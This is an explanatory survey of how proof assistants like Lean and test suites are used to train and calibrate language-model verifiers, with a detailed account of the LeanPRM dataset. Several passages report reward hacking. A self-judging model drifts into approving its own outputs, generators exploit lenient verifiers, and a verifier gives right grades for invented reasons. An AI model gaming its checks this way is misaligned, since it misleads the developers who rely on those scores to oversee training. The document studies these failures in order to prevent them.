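# Proof assistants and unit tests as anchors for natural-language verifiers

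## What it means to check a verifier against a proof assistant or a test suite

A verifier is a language model that reads work such as a mathematical proof in ordinary prose, a change to a program, or an explanation of either, and judges whether it is correct. Developers use verifiers to grade answers, to choose among several attempts at a problem, and to supply the score in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to make higher-scoring outputs more likely. Verifiers make mistakes, but some of the work they judge can be checked more reliably by other means. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that checks proofs written in its own formal language. A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. Either check serves as an anchor when people use its verdicts to train, correct or calibrate a verifier.

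Demand for verifiers comes mostly from the volume of work that needs checking. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open mathematical problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% came with a complete Lean certificate, and that within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and fourteen others had needed repairs. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted that humans had apparently understood almost none of them yet. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) calls the release industrial pollution, because mathematics vets its results through human attention, which is finite. That seems too harsh for results that Lean has certified, but the premise about attention is hard to dispute. In *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich writes that many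 colleagues already run their drafts through a model before posting, and that this sometimes catches serious mistakes. Programming has the same problem. According to *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), producing a sophisticated candidate solution is now easier for coding agents than reliably verifying it.

### How a verifier drifts with the generator it scores

Training a verifier requires examples with known verdicts. These are expensive for long proofs, so developers often have models produce them. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a loop in which a verifier scores a generator's proofs, the generator improves, and the verifier then uses extra computation to label the new, harder proofs without human annotation. The resulting model did well on competition mathematics, so the loop can work. But if the generator and verifier both fail to recognize a kind of error, nothing in the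 loop is designed to catch it.

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to follow instructions, such as writing exactly three bullet points that mention Paris. The model wrote the responses and also judged them against a checklist, and its reward was the share of items it approved. Over 400 training steps, its reward rose while its score on IFEval, a benchmark of automatically checkable instructions, fell from 73.9% to 55.1%, as measured by a rule-based checker outside the training loop. A model in this position can raise its reward by writing better responses or by approving more of the responses it already writes. Both changes go through the same parameters, and the training objective rewards both equally. Dash and colleagues call the result "always-yes collapse".

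As part of their remedy, they kept training the model as a verifier on examples with known item-level labels, which served as an anchor. They also added examples from the model's current output and a penalty on approvals within failed responses. The score reached 77.0% after 100 steps. This was a modest improvement on the starting point, since runs with a separate, stronger verifier reached 84% by step 200.

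A separate verifier with frozen parameters can't become more permissive, but the generator can still learn to exploit its errors. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained one model against deliberately degraded verifiers while an exact checker scored the same outputs. With one of these verifiers, the reported score ended at 0.940 while the exact score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The model's explanations cited eight features of a decision where three would do, which made the cited set trivially sufficient. Training on the exact score instead raised that score to an average of 0.871. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found the same problem developing more slowly in medical question answering, where a policy trained on a weak verifier peaked on an outside benchmark at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

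An anchor is not enough, because the reward also has to use it sensibly. *V1* (2026) rewards the generator for passing every test and the verifier for scoring solutions in line with the test results. The first designs still collapsed. When the verifier earned partial credit for near misses, it gave every solution a score around 0.5. In another failure, the generator drifted toward plainly wrong solutions because the verifier could easily judge them accurately. *V1* fixed the problem of 0.5 scores by rewarding the verifier only when its score came within 0.2 of the true value.

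### How Lean checks a proof

Take the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. An informal proof runs: write the numbers as a + a and b + b; their sum is (a + b) + (a + b), which is even. In Lean this becomes:

```
theorem sum_even (m n : ℕ) (hm : Even m) (hn : Even n) :
    Even (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

Everything before `:= by` is the statement that if two natural numbers m and n are both even, so is m + n. The definition of `Even` comes from Mathlib, Lean's main library. The next three lines are tactics, commands that advance the proof. The first two unpack the assumptions into numbers a and b with m = a + a and n = b + b. The last gives a + b as the number whose double is m + n and uses an automatic procedure called `omega` for the arithmetic. If it gave a + a instead, `omega` would fail and Lean would report an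 error at that line.

Lean tactics can be long and complicated programs, but a bug in one can't make a false theorem pass. The Lean Language Reference explains that each tactic produces a term in Lean's core logic, and that the kernel, a minimal program, does nothing but check these terms. The kernel's acceptance means only that the statement follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. An import might contain `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof, and the theorem would still show as checked. Users catch this by listing the axioms on which the theorem depends.

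The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones. For high-risk cases, it recommends a tool called comparator, which takes the statement from a separate trusted file and replays the proof through the kernel, where the code that built the proof can't interfere.

Even the kernel has had bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", produced with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about a simple arithmetic sequence. It contained no `sorry`, and Lean accepted it because of a gap in the kernel's handling of certain data types. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian on the forum Tildes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a proof of `False`, from which anything follows, and the developers pushed a fix an hour after the report.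 According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), comparator would not have stopped the exploit, and an independently written checker didn't have the same bug but had previously had a different one. Such bugs matter to anyone who trains a model against Lean, because training rewards any proof that Lean accepts. For most purposes, though, an error is much more likely to be in the statement being proved than in the kernel.

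### What autoformalization adds

In autoformalization, a model translates informal mathematics into Lean and sometimes writes the formal proof as well. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) separates two requirements on the translated statement, that it compile and that it be faithful. Lean checks whether the statement compiles, meaning that it parses and type-checks, but not whether it is faithful, meaning that it makes the same mathematical claim as the original.

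*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives an example based on the informal theorem "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." A faithful Lean version assumes that the set K is not empty, which the English sentence does not state. Without that assumption, the formal statement is false because an empty set has no point where a maximum could occur. A third version swaps the order of the quantifiers, so that for every y in K there is some x in K with f(y) ≤ f(x). This is trivially true because x can equal y. Current translation pipelines accept all three versions.

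The two bad translations cause opposite errors. If the non-emptiness assumption is missing, no formal proof exists, and a system that treats failure to find one as rejection would reject a correct informal proof, which is a false negative. If the quantifiers are swapped, Lean accepts a one-line proof regardless of the quality of the informal one, so the system can accept a bad argument, which is a false positive.

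Kallel and El Louadi (2026) argue in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* that a machine can't, even in principle, check whether a formal statement is faithful to the informal question. A mechanical comparison needs both sides in formal language, so the question would have to be formalized a second time, and that version would need checking too. The chain ends only when a person judges that a formal text has the intended informal meaning. They also measured how much this leaves a person to read. For ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026, the Lean proofs came to 20.6 MB and the statements to 55.6 KB, a ratio of 379 to 1. But the statements introduced 218 definitions of their own where they might have used Mathlib's, and a reader has to compare each one with its standard meaning. Four weeks after publication, mathematicians were still disputing whether the formal statement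 of one result, a counterexample to a conjecture of Alain Connes, was faithful.

The argument rules out a guarantee but not estimates, which people rely on in practice. *FaithSieve* (2026) has a language model score whether a Lean statement keeps the same objects, direction of implication and order of quantifiers as the informal step, and discards the statement if a critical score is too low. This judgment is narrower than whether the proof is right, and probably easier, but the model can still get it wrong. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* describes a benchmark of 68 problems. AI formalized the 18 that had no existing Lean statement, and Epoch AI's staff reviewed those but still warn that errors may exist.

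### How a test suite judges a program

Here is a small Python function that should return the largest number in a list.

```
def largest(xs):
    best = 0
    for x in xs:
        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best
```

A test gives an input and the output it should produce. Suppose a function should return the largest number in a list. It returns 3 on [3, 1, 2] and 5 on [5], so it would pass a suite with only those two tests. But on [−4, −2] it returns 0 instead of −2, because `best` starts at zero and no negative number is larger. The suite exposes this fault only if its author thought to include a list of negative numbers. The author can also get the expected output wrong. If they wrote −4 as the answer for [−4, −2], perhaps because they were thinking of absolute size, the test would reject a correct program.

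In large software projects, the tests usually come from the project's own history. The pipeline in *The Verification Horizon* takes a change that developers have merged, separates the repair from the tests that came with it, and restores the code to its earlier state. It keeps the tests only if they fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. These tests can distinguish those two versions, but they may still accept a third version that is wrong in a new way, or check behavior that the task description never mentions. The Qwen Team found tests that hard-coded a typo as the expected output, so a sensible solution would fail them. Training a model on weak tests also rewards it for bad code that passes them.

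### What follows from a pass and from a failure

A Lean proof establishes the formal statement. It is evidence that an informal proof is correct only if the formal statement faithfully translates the informal one and the formal argument follows the informal argument. The second condition is needed because an automatic prover may find a different, valid proof of a true theorem even when the informal proof contains a bad step.

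A failed attempt in Lean establishes very little. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) sorts attempts into five outcomes: proved, compiled but unproved, ill-typed, timed out, and never translated. An ill-typed statement points to a bad translation. A statement that compiles but stays unproved may be false, or may need a fact that the library lacks. A timeout may only mean that the search needed more time. To show that a statement is false, Lean has to prove its negation. Without that proof, the case is unresolved and should not be counted against the answer.

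For tests, unlike Lean, failure is the more informative outcome. A failure usually exposes a real fault if the test is correct, whereas a pass covers only the inputs that someone tried. A verifier therefore gets its best evidence about bad work from tests and about good work from Lean. Treating either source as a yes-or-no oracle ignores this difference.

### Three uses of an anchor

Developers can use the anchor's verdicts as training labels. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) label the steps of informal proofs with Lean's verdicts and train a verifier that then works without Lean. The trained verifier takes little compute to run. But if a label is wrong, the verifier learns the anchor's mistake and repeats it on cases the anchor never checked.

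An anchor can also be used to set a threshold for trusting a verifier's verdicts, without changing the verifier's parameters. This relies on calibration, which is how closely the verifier's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated verifier gives 1,000 verdicts with 90% confidence, about 900 of them are correct. Comparing verdicts with the anchor's results shows whether the verifier is well calibrated and where to set the threshold. Bourigault and colleagues apply a threshold to Lean's own evidence, and their system abstains when too few candidate answers have proofs. A threshold can become outdated, however, because the verifier needs to be calibrated on the current generator's outputs, as Dash and colleagues point out. Those outputs change as the generator trains, so a check on an old held-out set may no longer apply.

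The remaining use of a proof assistant is to provide evidence at judging time. *FaithSieve* runs Lean on single steps and gives the results to the model that judges the proof. The model can weigh a failed step against its own reading instead of treating the failure as final. This requires a Lean run for every judgment, and it works only if the model weighs the evidence well.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

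All three uses invite the same measurement: how often do verifier and anchor agree? The number is easy to get and easy to misread.

Suppose each is right 90% of the time, verdicts are simply "correct" or "incorrect", and the errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

If a verifier and its anchor are each right 90% of the time and err independently, they agree on 82% of cases. Every disagreement then marks a case where one of them is wrong, which a person could inspect. If they err on exactly the same cases, they agree on 100%, but each is still right only 90% of the time and no disagreements reveal the errors. Training a verifier on an anchor's labels pushes toward this second situation to the extent that the verifier learns the anchor's mistakes.

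Language models' errors do not appear to be independent. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested four commercial models on 200 proofs labeled by their Lean pipeline. Each model judged every step correctly in roughly 72% to 80% of the proofs. If their errors were independent, all four models would be expected to fail together on fewer than one proof, but they did so on 26. Some of these proofs may be hard for any reader, and others may have wrong labels that the models were right to disagree with. The count can't distinguish the two, which is a problem for anyone who wants to validate one model by polling three others.

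The agreement rate also depends on the mix of cases. If 90% of the proofs in a sample are correct, a verifier that accepts everything agrees with a perfect anchor 90% of the time, even though it has collapsed in the way Dash and colleagues describe. Reporting false positive and false negative rates separately exposes this, since the verifier's false positive rate is 100%.

### What low coverage hides

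Coverage is the share of cases on which the anchor returns a usable verdict. Suppose an anchor that is always right resolves 300 of 1,000 proofs, and the verifier agrees with it on 95% of those. The verifier is then right on 285 proofs and wrong on 15. Its accuracy on the other 700 is unknown, so its accuracy on the whole set could be anywhere from 28.5%, if it is wrong on all 700, to 98.5%, if it is right on all of them.

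In general, with coverage c and agreement a, accuracy lies between ca and ca + (1 − c). This range is 1 − c wide, here 70 points, and collecting more proofs at the same coverage doesn't narrow it. Neither extreme is likely, but assuming that the verifier is also 95% accurate on the unresolved proofs means assuming that they resemble the resolved ones. That is doubtful, because proofs tend to go unresolved when the mathematics is hard to translate, the library lacks relevant results or the argument is long, and a verifier may well struggle with some of the same proofs.

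The problem is worse when an anchor returns only acceptances, as a Lean pipeline does when it never tries to prove the negation. Every case it resolves is then marked correct, so a verifier that accepts everything would agree with it perfectly. High agreement on these cases is consistent with any false positive rate, and false positives are usually what people want the anchor to catch.

Experts can narrow the range directly by grading a sample of the proofs the anchor left unresolved. Suppose they grade a random 100 of the 700 unresolved proofs and find that the verifier was right on 80. The estimated accuracy for the whole set becomes (285 + 560)/1,000, or 84.5%, with a sampling error of about 5 or 6 points either way. That is well below the verifier's 95% accuracy on the resolved proofs.

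## LeanPRM, a verifier of informal proofs trained on Lean's verdicts

A process reward model (PRM) is a verifier that scores each step of a solution, and training one requires examples whose steps are labeled correct or incorrect. When a problem has a short final answer, developers can estimate these labels by having a model finish a partial solution many times and counting how often it reaches the right answer. Proofs have no final answer to check, so LeanPRM, which Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues released in October 2026, takes its labels from Lean. Once trained, the verifier reads proofs in ordinary prose and works without Lean.

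### How Lean labels a prose step

The pipeline starts from about 17,800 theorem statements that were already in Lean, mostly from the public collections NuminaMath-LEAN and Lean-Workbook. This avoids much of the trouble with autoformalization. For each statement, a model, usually Claude Sonnet 5, writes a proof in a single attempt. Each step of the proof has a sentence of prose and a line of Lean that should do the same thing.

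The model gets no feedback from Lean. With feedback, it would correct its mistakes or give up, and the verifier needs those mistakes as training data. The model is also never prompted to write a wrong proof, so the errors come from real attempts that failed.

One theorem in the corpus says that for every k ≥ 2 and every bound N, some number n larger than N divides the sum of the k-th powers of its own divisors. The model's attempt, with the prose shortened, went like this:

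| Step | Prose | Lean | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fix a bound N. | `intro N` | correct |
| 2 | Try n = 1. | `use 1` | correct |
| 3 | It remains to show that 1 > N and that the divisibility holds. | `constructor` | correct |
| 4 | Check that 1 > N. | `exact absurd rfl (by decide)` | incorrect |
| 5 | The only divisor of 1 is 1, so the divisibility holds. | `simp [Nat.divisors_one]` | incorrect |

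Step 4 fails because N could be 5. The pipeline labels the first failing step and every step after it incorrect, so step 5 gets a negative label even though it is true. Step 2 gets a positive label even though choosing n = 1 causes the proof to fail, because Lean accepts a bad choice until a later step has to prove something about it.

Lean can also reject a line when the mathematics is correct. Another attempt shows that if d divides n, then 2^d − 1 divides 2^n − 1, using the fact that x − y divides x^m − y^m. The Lean line fails because it cites the matching library lemma in a form that the installed version of Mathlib doesn't accept.

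A second model call tries to separate these cases using the statement, the steps and Lean's error messages. If the proof compiled and the prose matches it, every step counts as correct. If the argument is wrong or incomplete, the model records the first failing step and assigns it one of ten error classes. If only the syntax is wrong, the model can try once to patch the Lean line, and the patched proof must compile. The model discards attempts in which the prose and the Lean code describe different mathematics.

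When patching, the model may fix a parenthesis or a renamed identifier, but it may not swap one tactic for another or add a hint. This stops it from repairing the mathematics. It also means that a true step cannot get a positive label if its tactic is slightly too weak to prove it.

### What the corpus contains

The finished corpus has 10,634 proofs, of which 6,370 are correct and 4,264 are incorrect. It has 152,005 step labels, about 14 per proof, and none of them came from humans. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues held out 200 proofs, half of them correct, as a benchmark called LeanPRM-Bench.

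In the two main sources, about 75% of the NuminaMath proofs are incorrect, while 94% of the Lean-Workbook proofs are correct. A verifier could therefore get the overall verdict right on about 84% of these proofs just by recognizing the problem's source. To remove this shortcut, the training set repeats proofs with the rarer verdict until each source has equal numbers of correct and incorrect examples. Each incorrect Lean-Workbook proof appears roughly 17 times, but the set still contains few distinct errors from that source.

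The prose can also reveal the label. Filters remove any proof that mentions Lean or its tactics, and any incorrect proof whose failing step contains an admission of error such as "does not follow". But the filters only match listed phrases, so the attempt with n = 1 stayed in the corpus even though the inequality is described as the weak point of the construction in the full prose of step 4. A verifier could learn to spot such admissions without checking any mathematics. The problem is probably small, since the phrase filter removed only 2.3% of the incorrect proofs that the current procedure produced.

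### How the reward works

The verifier reads a theorem and its numbered steps, writes out its reasoning, labels each step and gives an overall verdict. Its reward is

r = 0.7 × R + 0.3 × V

where V is 1 if the overall verdict is right and 0 otherwise. If the proof contains an error, R is the product of two fractions: the share of correct steps that the verifier labels correct, and the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. If the proof contains no error, R is 1 when the verifier labels every step correct and 0 otherwise.

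If steps 5 and 6 of a six-step proof are incorrect, a verifier that flags only step 6 labels all four correct steps correctly and one of the two incorrect ones. Its overall verdict, "incorrect", is right, so its reward is 0.7 × (1 × 1/2) + 0.3 = 0.65. If it flagged every step from step 4 onward, its reward would be 0.7 × (3/4 × 1) + 0.3 = 0.825. Flagging one step too early lowers the reward less than flagging one step too late here, because the proof has more correct steps than incorrect ones. The opposite holds when the error is near the start of a proof.

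A verifier that accepts everything earns nothing on this proof but the full reward on every correct one, so it would average 0.5 on an even mix. The training method discourages this strategy. The verifier answers each proof eight times, and training favors the answers that score above the average of the eight. If all eight accept an incorrect proof, the verifier learns nothing from it, but if one flags the error, training makes that answer more likely. The labels are also fixed in advance, so approving more steps doesn't raise the reward on incorrect proofs, whereas it did raise the reward for the instruction-following model that Dash and colleagues describe.

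### The comparison with human labels

The main baseline is PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 step labels from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). Paid human labelers marked steps in 75,000 model-written solutions to competition problems with short answers. For most of the data, they stopped at the first wrong step. Most of the solutions looked convincing but reached a wrong answer, and only about 14% reached the correct answer.

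Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues converted these labels to their own format and trained two copies of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, one on each dataset. They used the same settings for both copies, with 500 updates of 64 proofs each. To test whether training in mathematics is enough to make a verifier, they trained a third copy to solve NuminaMath problems and rewarded it for correct final answers.

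Of the five benchmarks, only LeanPRM-Bench comes from the same pipeline as the training data. *Hard2Verify* (2025) contains solutions by frontier models to recent olympiad problems. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions, from grade-school to olympiad level, in which experts marked the earliest error. PRMBench tests for specific weaknesses of step-level verifiers, and IMO-GradingBench contains human-graded proofs of 30 olympiad problems. The benchmarks use different metrics, so scores are comparable only within a column.

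| Verifier | LeanPRM-Bench | Hard2Verify | ProcessBench | PRMBench | IMO-GradingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 48.2 | 37.1 | 74.3 | 42.5 | 53.8 |
| Trained to solve problems | 48.3 | 33.6 | 71.2 | 41.5 | 52.4 |
| Trained on PRM800K | 60.3 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 43.3 | 57.0 |
| Trained on LeanPRM | 74.7 | 72.8 | 74.9 | 47.4 | 66.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, prompted | 71.7 | 83.1 | 84.9 | 48.6 | 80.7 |
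| Claude Opus 5, prompted | 80.3 | 81.0 | 84.5 | 47.6 | 81.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, prompted | 78.3 | 86.0 | 84.7 | 48.6 | 85.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 75.3 | 85.5 | 79.8 | 47.1 | 83.2 |

The verifier trained on LeanPRM beat the one trained on PRM800K on four benchmarks and lost by 8.1 points on ProcessBench. Its largest lead, 14.4 points on LeanPRM-Bench, is the least informative, because that benchmark shares the training data's generators and labeling rules. The leads of 9.7 points on Hard2Verify and 9.4 on IMO-GradingBench are better evidence. Training a model to solve problems raised its accuracy on final answers from 30.0% to 47.5%, but it verified no better than the untrained one.

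Some of the gain over the untrained model probably comes from learning the answer format. The untrained model scored 37.1% on Hard2Verify, where guessing would give 50% because the score averages the accuracies on correct and incorrect solutions. The evaluation counts an answer it can't parse as wrong. The PRM800K verifier learned the same format, so this matters much less for the main comparison.

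On IMO-GradingBench, arguably the most important benchmark here, the commercial models lead by 14 to 19 points. Anyone who needs a few reliable verdicts would do better to prompt one of them. The argument for a 4B verifier is that it can give a very large number of verdicts with little compute.

A verifier can be used to choose among several attempts at a proof. The LeanPRM and PRM800K verifiers output only yes or no, so each choice was made at random among the proofs the verifier accepted. With 16 attempts per IMO-GradingBench problem, the chosen proof was correct 35.9% of the time with the LeanPRM verifier and 33.2% with the PRM800K verifier, against 32.4% for a random pick from all 16. The PRM800K verifier accepted about 79% of all proofs, though only 30% were correct.

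The 3.5-point gain is smaller than the LeanPRM verifier's score of 66.4% on this benchmark would suggest. With that score, and with 30% of proofs correct, at least 39% of the proofs it accepts should be correct when all the problems are pooled. But the verifier selects among attempts at a single problem, which can't help much when nearly all of them are right or nearly all are wrong. Part of its accuracy may also come from accepting more proofs on easier problems, which doesn't help it choose between attempts at the same problem.

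A larger base model didn't help much. The 8B verifier reached 75.0% on LeanPRM-Bench, level with the 4B one, and training barely changed its scores on ProcessBench and PRMBench.

### How good the labels are

To check the labels, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 read 100 proofs from the pool as it stood before the last filter. The model didn't see the labels and had to name the first incorrect step, if any. It gave a usable answer for 99 proofs. It found an error in one of the 52 that Lean had labeled correct. Of the 47 labeled incorrect, it found an error in 27 and no error in 20.

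Because of Lean, LeanPRM's positive labels are more reliable than its negative ones. A positive label is wrong mainly when the Lean code doesn't match the prose and the second model misses the mismatch. A failed line is much weaker evidence about the prose. Bourigault and colleagues would leave such a case unresolved, but LeanPRM labels it negative unless the second model patches or discards it.

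A further audit looked at where the bad negatives come from. Six of the ten error classes describe faults in the mathematics, such as an invalid inequality bound, and four describe faults in the formalization, such as a lemma whose formal conditions don't hold. The judge read 30 flagged steps from each formalization class and found between 23 and 28 of them sound. In each of the two largest mathematical classes, unjustified assumptions and invalid inequality bounds, it found 13 of 30 sound.

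Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues then removed every attempt whose first failure fell in a formalization class. These made up 35.8% of the incorrect attempts, and removing them reduced the corpus from 13,007 proofs to 10,634.

Many labels are still wrong after filtering. In the two mathematical classes audited, 26 of the 60 steps were sound, or 43%, with a sampling range of about 32% to 56%. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues report that in most of these cases the step's Lean line failed and the second model then misclassified the step. The audit didn't cover the other four mathematical classes. If the same rate held across all six, about 1,800 of the 4,264 proofs labeled incorrect would have their first error marked in the wrong place or contain no error. A false failure also makes the labels for that step and every later step negative, so one at step 5 of a 14-step proof produces ten negative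 labels.

The 43% comes from a model's judgments and could be too high or too low. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model from the same family, accepted 96.4% of valid proofs but caught only 37.9% of invalid ones. A judge that lenient would find no error in about 29 of 47 incorrect proofs, so the 20 in the first audit could occur even if every label were correct. Opus 5 is probably stricter, and leniency alone doesn't explain why it found so many more sound steps in the formalization classes. But the prompt for the second audit stated that a proof checker had flagged the step as the first incorrect one, which may have made the judge more likely to find fault. A few dozen steps graded by mathematicians would be better evidence than either audit.

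Noise of this size would also limit what LeanPRM-Bench can measure. If 43% of its 100 incorrect proofs had the wrong step labeled as the first error, a perfect verifier would match the labels on only about 78% of the benchmark. Opus 5 scored 80.3%. The 4B and 8B LeanPRM verifiers may have tied because both were close to the highest score the labels allow.

### The proofs that all four commercial models mislabeled

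Some of the 26 proofs that all four commercial models got wrong appear to have faulty labels. A LeanPRM verifier from a longer training run on partly different data matched the labels exactly on 8 of the 26. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues present one of these eight as a proof whose error only their verifier caught.

The theorem is that among any 1,985 distinct numbers whose prime factors are all below 26, there are four whose product is a perfect fourth power. There are nine such primes, so the numbers fall into 2^9 = 512 types according to whether each prime's exponent is odd or even. The product of two numbers of the same type is a square. Step 5 is the claim, by induction, that any n of these numbers contain at least (n − 512)/2 separate pairs of the same type. Lean rejected the step, and the second model classified it as an unjustified assumption.

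The prose argument for step 5 looks sound, however. If there are more than 512 numbers, two must share a type. Setting that pair aside and applying the claim to the remaining n − 2 numbers gives at least 1 + (n − 514)/2 = (n − 512)/2 pairs in total.

The gap seems to be at step 6, which counts the pairs by the square roots of their products. Different pairs can have the same root, so there can be fewer roots than pairs. For example, 2 × 8 and 1 × 16 both equal 16, so both pairs have root 4. The proof is easy to repair, since two separate pairs with the same root have a fourth power as their combined product, but the written proof omits this step. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both objected first at step 6. If the gap is there, they were right, and the trained verifier matched a label that reflects a problem in the Lean line.

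Another of the eight depends on a labeling convention. A 19-step proof derives a useful inequality, introduces a name for a sum in its last step, and stops before reaching the conclusion. Every step is true, but LeanPRM's rule is to mark the last step of such an unfinished proof incorrect. The commercial models accepted all 19 steps. They should have detected that the proof was unfinished, but their prompt didn't instruct them to mark a harmless definition as the error.

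The trained verifier made a mistake on 12 of the 128 proofs that all four commercial models labeled exactly. In one, all four models flagged an algebraic identity with a wrong coefficient, but the trained verifier accepted it.

### Why the verifier lost on ProcessBench

Labeling conventions may also explain much of the loss on ProcessBench. Zheng and colleagues told their annotators to count a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution. Lean rejects a line without an adequate proof whether or not the gap matters, so a verifier trained on Lean's labels should tend to flag an error too early by ProcessBench's standard.

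Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues found such a trend in the longer training run. After 532, 1,282 and 1,332 updates, the verifier placed 158, 236 and 379 flags before the experts' first error. Noisy labels could produce the same trend by training the verifier to reject sound steps. But the jump from 236 to 379 came within 50 updates of switching to the filtered corpus, which should be less noisy and has a larger share of unjustified assumptions. This fits the explanation from conventions somewhat better, though nobody has yet audited the early flags. A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that ProcessBench's short solutions closely resemble those in PRM800K.

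Human labels aren't fully reliable either. People, like Lean, are more dependable when a solution is right than when they have to locate an error. On the hardest problems in ProcessBench, the first three experts agreed on 80% of the correct solutions but only 48% of the incorrect ones. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of all solutions because no three out of five experts agreed. For PRM800K, labelers passed the screening test if they matched the researchers' answers at least 75% of the time.

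### What the comparison can't separate

The comparison with PRM800K doesn't show how much Lean contributed, because the two datasets differ in the kind of text, the difficulty of the problems and the model that wrote the solutions, as well as in who labeled the steps. Training on proofs may by itself make a verifier better at judging them. The obvious control is to train on the same LeanPRM proofs with labels from a model judge, which Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues acknowledge they didn't do. Either set of labels could turn out better, since Lean's positive labels look very good but a strong judge might well produce better negative ones.

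The pipeline also relies heavily on Claude models, which wrote the proofs, audited the labels and apparently classified the failures. Lean limits the resulting errors, because a false claim won't compile even if every model accepts it. But Lean doesn't check whether the prose matches the formal line or whether a failure is mathematical, and the models could make the same mistakes in those judgments. An auditor from another model family would have been a useful check. In *AdvancedMathBench*, GPT-5.5 at its highest setting caught 73.3% of invalid proofs, about twice the rate of Claude Opus 4.8, though it also rejected more valid ones.

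### Training on formal text or on expert grades

The noise in LeanPRM comes largely from pairing prose with Lean. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids the pairing by training on formal text alone. Its method, FoVer, has small models solve logic puzzles and grade-school word problems in formal notation. Z3, an automatic solver for logical formulas, and Isabelle, a proof assistant like Lean, then label the steps.

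Z3 checks whether a step's premises and the negation of its conclusion can all be true together. If they can't, the step is valid. Suppose the premises are A, A → B and B → C. The step from A and A → B to B passes. A step from B and A → B to C fails, because both premises can be true while C is false. It should have cited B → C instead of A → B. With Isabelle, the pipeline runs the proof once for each step, with `sorry` in all the other steps. Each label therefore concerns a single step, and a sound step after an error still counts as correct, unlike in LeanPRM.

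A bad translation of the original word problem does little harm here. One training example adds 2010 − 2022 + 2005 to a person's age, which is almost certainly a mistranslation, but each step still either follows from the stated premises or doesn't. The labels are imperfect judgments of the mathematics, because an Isabelle step can fail when its tactic is too weak to prove a true claim, but they do describe the same text that the verifier reads.

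Training on 40,000 of these steps made verifiers better at judging steps written in prose. Kamoi and colleagues measured how often a verifier scores a correct step above an incorrect one on ProcessBench. The rate rose from 67.4% to 77.3% for a verifier based on Llama 3.1 8B, and from 75.9% to 85.8% for one based on Qwen 2.5 7B. As with LeanPRM, the gain was smaller when the verifiers chose among whole solutions. With seven solutions to each problem, average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rose by less than two points.

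The FoVer verifiers also became too strict in places. One lowered its score for a step from 1.00 to 0.68, apparently because the step rounded 5.444… to 5.44, which didn't affect the answer. A more serious limit is that the training problems are easy and the test problems have definite answers, so the results give little evidence of how well the verifiers would judge long, open-ended proofs.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* does train on such proofs, without a proof assistant. Its verifier's training starts with grades that mathematical experts gave to model-written proofs: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for a fatal flaw. The middle grade lets an expert record a gap without failing the proof, while Lean's verdict on a line has no middle grade.

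Early in the project, the verifier could earn the full reward by giving the right grade for invented reasons. The developers therefore also had experts grade its critiques, and trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to check whether the faults it named were real. Adding the meta-verifier's score to the reward raised the average quality of the critiques, as measured by the meta-verifier, from 0.85 to 0.96, while the grades stayed equally accurate. LeanPRM has no such check. Its reward requires the verifier to write out its reasoning but doesn't depend on its content, so a correct label earns full credit even if the reasoning is wrong.

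As the proofs grew harder, DeepSeek automated the labeling. The pipeline samples several critiques of a proof, and the meta-verifier votes on whether the faults in them are real. If the vote upholds enough of the critiques that gave the lowest grade, the proof gets that grade. If the vote upholds no faults, the proof gets full marks. Otherwise the developers discard the proof or send it to an expert. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. *DeepSeekMath-V2* reports that the automatic labels aligned well with expert judgments but gives no rate of agreement.

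Experts confirmed that the generator trained against this verifier fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues leave training a generator to future work, so their results don't show how the LeanPRM verifier would hold up against a generator that learns to exploit its errors. Keeping its labels up to date during such training would also be awkward, because the pipeline can label a proof only if every step has a matching line of Lean.

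## CovCal, a rule for trusting Lean when most answers stay unproved

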